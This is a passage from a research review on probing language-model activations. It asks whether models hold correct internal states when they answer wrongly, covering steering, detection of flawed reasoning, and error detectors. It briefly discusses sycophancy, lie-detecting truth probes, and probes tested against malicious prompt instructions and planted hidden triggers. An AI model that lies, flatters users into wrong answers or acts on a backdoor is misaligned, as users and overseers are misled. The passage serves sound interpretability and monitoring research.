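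If so, a truth probe may be working correctly when it seems to miss sycophancy. In the data Ying and colleagues used, the user claims expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, before suggesting an answer. That claim could reasonably persuade a model that the answer is correct. If it did, the model would not be lying when it gave that answer, and a probe that reads the model's own assessment of the truth shouldn't detect a lie.

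An experiment with the oranges could separate the possibilities by combining both kinds of pressure with an ordinary edit. The original conversation establishes that Noah left oranges in the garage, and the question is whether he did. The user has read the same conversation and has no other information. The table shows what each kind of probe should read if the model gives the answer in the third column:

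| Change | Did Noah leave oranges? | Model's answer | Probe for the answer | Probe for the model's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt asks for a wrong answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The user says Noah didn't | Yes | No | No | "Yes" if only the answer changed, "no" if the assessment did |
| B's reply becomes "he didn't" | No | No | No | No |

The instruction to answer wrongly is the control, because it gives the model no reason to reassess the facts. If a probe's reading changes to "no" under this instruction, the probe is tracking the answer, so its reading after the user's opinion can't show whether the model's assessment changed. If the reading holds under the instruction but changes after the user's opinion, that is evidence that the assessment changed. If it holds in both cases, the user's opinion has probably changed only the model's answer.

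For this to work, the truth, the user's opinion and the model's answer must vary independently in the probe's training data. The experimenter should then freeze the probe, read it after the question but before the answer, and give a text classifier all the text the model has received up to that point. The user's opinion could still change what the probe's direction means, as the long conversation about chakras may have done. The same kind of control would help here, using a fact the user hasn't disputed, such as whether B left watermelons in the garage.

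## When the answer is wrong, does the model still hold the right state?

A model that gives the wrong answer sometimes still holds the right state. When a prompt states a fact outright, a probe can recover that fact on some of the questions the model gets wrong. But the model's scores for the possible answers often contain the same information, so a probe is often unnecessary. When a model fails to detect something, such as a gap in an argument, probes tend to fail on the same cases.

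### Reading facts where the text states them

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built an early tool for turning a model's activations into a list of facts. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", simple probes first identify what each token names, such as a person or a job. The method then matches jobs to people by comparing their activations within a "binding subspace", a set of directions along which linked words have similar values. In this subspace, "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist", so the method outputs the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

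Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The researchers then tested the probes in three settings where models' answers contradicted the text: malicious instructions in the prompt, hidden triggers planted during training, and gender bias. The decoded propositions stayed accurate in all three, which suggests that models often represent a text correctly and then answer unfaithfully.

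These probes read the activations at "Greg" and "nurse", which later text can't change in a left-to-right model. This protects the propositions from a malicious instruction that comes after the facts, but it also means they don't update when a later sentence says that Greg has quit. To find the current state, a probe has to read activations closer to the answer.

### The right action behind a wrong answer

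Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, probed the last token before the answer. Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, like "valve: inspect". The prompt then has 64 random tokens and ends with a line such as "The task for valve is:", which the model should complete with "inspect". Every prompt has new random pairs, so the model can't rely on word associations it learned in training.

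The experiment used 600 prompts on each of 16 open models, which had 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and was repeated with three random seeds. A linear probe was trained to predict the correct action from the residual stream. One third of the prompts was used to fit the probe, another third to choose the layer, and the final third to test it.

The main measure is the probe's accuracy on prompts that the model answered wrongly. Picking one of the eight listed actions at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Two models made too few errors to measure. Across the other 14, the probe's accuracy on errors averaged about 32%, which is 19.6 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6 points).

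Overall, the probe also failed on about two thirds of the models' errors. It was right on more than half of the errors in four models, with a maximum of 65% in OPT-1.3B, but was near or below the baseline in four others. The probe tended to be right on more of the errors in models that were better at the task.

A probe might find the right state by detecting which actions the prompt lists, or which came last. To check, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. The real probes beat that rate in 15 of the 16 models, by 0.371 on average.

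This control is less decisive than it looks, because it includes prompts that the model answers correctly, where a probe can succeed by reading the answer the model is about to give. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe scored 0.978 on the control and the model got 97.9% of its answers right. Even on errors alone, a probe could use a pair's position to guess the action. If a model mostly goes wrong on the first few pairs, a probe that always reads the first action will beat 12.5% on the errors without linking any noun to its action. A stricter control would use only the errors and compare the probe with the best guess from position.

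A second implementation, which used four pairs and no random tokens, showed a similar pattern. Across eight models, the probe identified the correct state in 47 to 80% of the cases where the model answered wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Detecting errors through disagreement

If the probe is sometimes right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them might reveal an error. Ravulapalli and colleagues gave each answer the score

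$$c = \begin{cases} +\,\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if the probe and the answer agree} \\ -\,\text{probe's confidence} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

They then measured how well $c$ separates correct answers from errors, compared with three methods that use only the model's output:

| Compared with | Gain in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between the model's two highest scores | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
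| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| The entropy of the model's answer probabilities | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The disagreement score had no clear advantage over entropy, even though it requires access to the activations and labelled examples to train a probe. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the gap between the model's two highest scores. This makes sense, because the probe can confidently identify the right action even when the model is about to name another one.

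A probe can keep working when the prompts change. In six models, a frozen probe still did better than the model's confidence after the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler. A frozen probe is less reliable when the model itself changes. In a follow-up, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a model with reinforcement learning on code, and the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 79%.

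### Steering the model towards the probe's reading

The next experiment in *Legible Failures* tried to correct the errors. Let $e$ be the action that the model names, $\hat c$ the one that the probe reads, and $\mu_c$ the average activation for action $c$ on the training prompts. The researchers replaced the activation $h$ at the last token with

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

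with $\alpha = 0.5$. When the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. These prompts had six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembled code.

Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The table shows six of them. The last two columns give the share of errors corrected when the researchers instead steered in a random direction or towards the answer they knew to be correct.

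| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Random direction | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
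| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

The results with random directions show that the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering towards the known answer corrected only 18% of the errors, so the activations at that layer have little effect on this model's output.

However, the procedure amounts to replacing the model's answer with the probe's. If steering always worked, the steered model would be exactly as accurate as the probe, and printing the probe's prediction would give the same result. The experiment shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that the unmodified model has the right action available in these activations and fails to use it.

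Steering also fails in many settings where probes succeed. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) trained probes on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. The probes could read the target variable from an early stage at every size, but steering along the same direction had no measurable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. Similarly, a probe could read the box-specific removal signal that Tang and colleagues found, but the answers hardly depended on it. *Legible Failures* differs in choosing a new target for each prompt and in moving from one average to another, and either difference may have helped its steering work.

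### When a later instruction overwrites a pair

In the main task, the noun-action pairs never change. A variant much closer to this report's subject adds a later instruction that gives a noun a new action. There, the probe for Pythia-1.4B recovered the correct action in 31% of the cases the model got wrong, which Ravulapalli and colleagues describe as near the baseline. The figure was similar (28%) when a pair applied only within a stated part of the prompt. Telling the model that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't help, as it answered 22% of the prompts correctly with that rule and 25% without it.

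The group concludes that the type of operation matters, since the prompts were matched for difficulty. This agrees with its probes on the boxes task, which decoded the original contents far better than the updated ones. So the best evidence that a model can hold the right state while answering wrongly comes from facts that don't change after the text first states them, and the evidence is weaker for facts that do. The test covers one small model, and it would help to know how often the probe decoded the old action instead.

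### A wrong answer with informative scores

The follow-up by Ravulapalli and Chadha also limits what the original finding can mean. The earlier comparison is between a probe and the model's final choice. The model computes a score for every candidate answer, but the final choice shows only which one scored highest, so the comparison leaves out most of the information in the output.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that has to report a label $Z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its last internal state $R$ is a perfect copy of $Z$, and its scores for the two answers are 0 and $Z-2$:

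| True label | Internal state | Score for "0" | Score for "1" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers "0", so it is wrong whenever the label is 1. A probe on its internal state gets all of these cases right. But the model's score for "1" also reveals the label, because it is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when the label is 1. Adding 1.5 to that score would make every answer correct, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model holds knowledge missing from its output scores.

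The general argument uses conditional entropy. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. If $S$ is the full set of scores and $\hat Z$ the answer, then

$$H(Z \mid \hat Z) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R)$$

because the model computes the scores from the state and the answer from the scores, and neither step can add information. In the example, the three values are 1, 0 and 0 bits. All the loss happens in the final choice. To show that the state holds something missing from the scores, one has to compare a decoder of $R$ with a decoder of $S$. Comparing a probe with $\hat Z$ can't show it.

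These inequalities assume perfect decoders, so they are hard to apply directly. The injectivity proof implies that the last state almost certainly identifies the whole prompt, so $H(Z \mid R)$ is zero whenever the prompt determines the answer. An experiment can compare only how easily decoders of limited power recover the answer from the state and from the scores.

### A model that always answers yes

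A real model comes close to this example. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The model answered "yes" for all 1,200, including the invalid ones.

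A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even though it had never seen the logical structures it was tested on. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". For the final activation $h_L$, this is

$$m = u^\top h_L$$

where $u$ is the difference between the output weights for the two words. The model answers "yes" if $m$ is positive. The margin had an AUC of 0.887 with no probe and no training. Valid conclusions usually got a higher margin than invalid ones, but all the margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

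Moving the threshold fixed most of the failure. When Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also gave 81%, mainly by centring the margins around zero.

| Model | Answers correct | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Correct with a new threshold |
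|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". The probe beat the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model and by about 0.01 in the larger two, so only a little information was easier to read from the activations than from the margin.

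The probe's score of 0.964 also overstates how well the model checks the logic. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, since a negated conclusion often sounds odd by itself. The best evidence comes from edits that swap two roles in a sentence and keep the same words. On these edits, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model must have combined the premises with the conclusion.

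In a second, simple state-tracking task, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to check a claim about where it ends up. The claimed position alone doesn't reveal the answer. The smallest model again always answered "yes". For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For four to six moves, these fell to 0.538 and 0.581. Here the model had mostly failed to work out the position, so a better threshold couldn't have helped much.

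Comparing the probe with the margin can therefore separate three faults in a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Probe | Margin | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| High AUC | Near 0.5 | The output doesn't reflect what the probe reads |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The model hasn't worked out the answer, or no linear probe can read it |

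A margin AUC far below 0.5 means the model separates conclusions that follow from those that don't, but swaps their answer letters. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUC fell as low as 0.03.

The same analysis would suit the edited conversations, because Llama-3.1-8B's preference for "no" on PragWorld could come from a badly placed threshold. Suppose it answers "no" both before and after "he didn't" becomes "he did". An experimenter can compare its margin for "yes" before and after the edit without a probe. If the margin rises sharply, but barely changes when "he didn't" becomes "he did not", then the change in meaning has affected the output, but not enough to change the answer.

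### Comparing the state with the scores

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the decoders on their own task, using two training stages of Pythia-1.4B and prompts with six pairs. One linear decoder used the model's last internal state, and the other used its scores for 25 candidate actions. The test prompts used wording that was not in either decoder's training data. On the model's errors late in training, neither decoder was clearly better. The difference in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was −0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. At the early stage, the decoder that used the scores was clearly better.

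They report no advantage for the state, but the late test was unlikely to detect one. The state decoder was right on 14% of the errors and the score decoder on 18%, while picking one of the six listed actions at random would be right 17% of the time. Because both decoders failed, comparing them gives little evidence about which source holds more information. Each had only about 20 training examples per action and had to handle new wording.

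The comparison also uses the last layer, whereas the successful probes used middle layers. In a separate run on the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a probe at a fixed layer recovered the correct action on 95% of the model's errors. The information may become harder to decode in later layers, or the probes' results may differ mainly because one probe was tested on new wording. Running the state decoder at every layer, with the same prompts and more training data, would distinguish between these explanations.

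When the model chose the wrong action, the correct one was seldom a close second. Among 193 late errors in the decoder comparison, it had the second-highest score in 43. In another set of 272 errors, the probe was right on 225, but the model gave the correct action at least a one-in-six probability in only 78 of those. So moving one threshold wouldn't fix most of these errors, although it did for the model that always said "yes". A decoder might still find the answer in the overall pattern of scores. So far, the original finding shows a gap between a probe's answer and the model's choice, but the cause is unknown.

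### Errors that the probe shares

In other cases, the activations seem to contain the same mistake as the answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked models to grade solutions to maths problems. Some solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, such as a missing essential step or steps in random order. All nine leading models solved at least 94% of the problems themselves, but GPT-5 recognised only 52% of the flawed solutions as flawed, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83%.

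They then trained probes on open models, including GPT-oss-20B, to predict whether the reasoning was valid. The probes used the last token of the solution, before the model began assessing it. On solutions the model later graded correctly, the probe reached about 89% accuracy. On flawed solutions the model wrongly accepted, it did worse than chance.

That failure alone proves little. Like the truth probes trained only on honest answers, this probe may have learned to predict the verdict the model was about to give, which was always correct in the training data. Sun and colleagues therefore trained another probe on data that included examples that had fooled the model. It still scored close to chance on such examples, which is much better evidence that the flaw was not linearly decodable at the end of the solution. The model might detect the flaw only later, while it writes its assessment,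 and this probe would miss that.

Patching showed that the final answer influences the verdict. The researchers took flawed solutions that the model had accepted and replaced the activations at the answer with those for a number larger by one. This changed the verdict in 56% of cases for GPT-oss-20B and 86% for Qwen3-235B. The result fits their explanation that models check the answer instead of the steps. It doesn't show that the models then detected the original flaw, since a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway.

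*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports a related problem in ten models that judged arguments without reasoning first. The plausibility of a conclusion affected every model's judgements about whether it followed from the premises. The directions for validity and plausibility overlap in the activations, so a probe for one may pick up the other, and the error can be in the activations as well as the answer.

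The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with *Legible Failures*. In that paper, the correct action is written in the prompt and the model only has to find it, whereas the model has to work out for itself where a proof is flawed. Most answer-changing edits fall between these cases. The words "he did" are in the text, but the model has to work out what they imply about the oranges. If it never does, there is no correct state for a probe to find.

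### What activations add to the output

To detect wrong answers in practice, one needs to know how much activations add to everything else that is available. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained a detector on the prompt, the text of the answer, its token probabilities and its consistency across repeated samples. They then added a probe's reading and measured the gain:

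$$\Delta_H = \text{AUC}(\text{output} + \text{activations}) - \text{AUC}(\text{output})$$

One task was to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about computer security.

| Model and task | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
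| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The output alone gave an AUC of 0.989, compared with 0.944 from activations. For Qwen, the catalogue number the model had produced was enough to give 0.983, partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data. The gains from activations on this task were tiny partly because there was little room for improvement. Activations closed about 14% of the remaining distance to a perfect score on catalogue numbers and 16 to 17% on multiple choice, so the two tasks differ less by this measure than in raw gains.

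A weak baseline makes activations look more useful. When the researchers removed the token probabilities and sampling statistics, the gain from activations grew, although the combined detector got worse. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain was 0.060 over a baseline given only the chosen option and 0.039 over one given the model's full response.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reversed their conclusion on this question between an early version of their paper, *Correctness Is a Direction*, and the current one, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The early version reported that a direction in the activations chose correct answers far more often than the model's own probabilities did. That comparison gave the direction an advantage, because it was fitted to 50 labelled examples and the probabilities were not.

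Other comparisons had similar results. Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote out conclusions instead of answering yes or no, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. That paper argues that a model need not represent whether its answer matches the world.

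The argument applies less to edited conversations, because the text shows whether Noah left the oranges. Activations could therefore add more there than they do for catalogue numbers. Measuring how much they add would require adding a probe for the edited fact to a detector that has the full conversation and the yes/no margin, then checking how much the detector improves.
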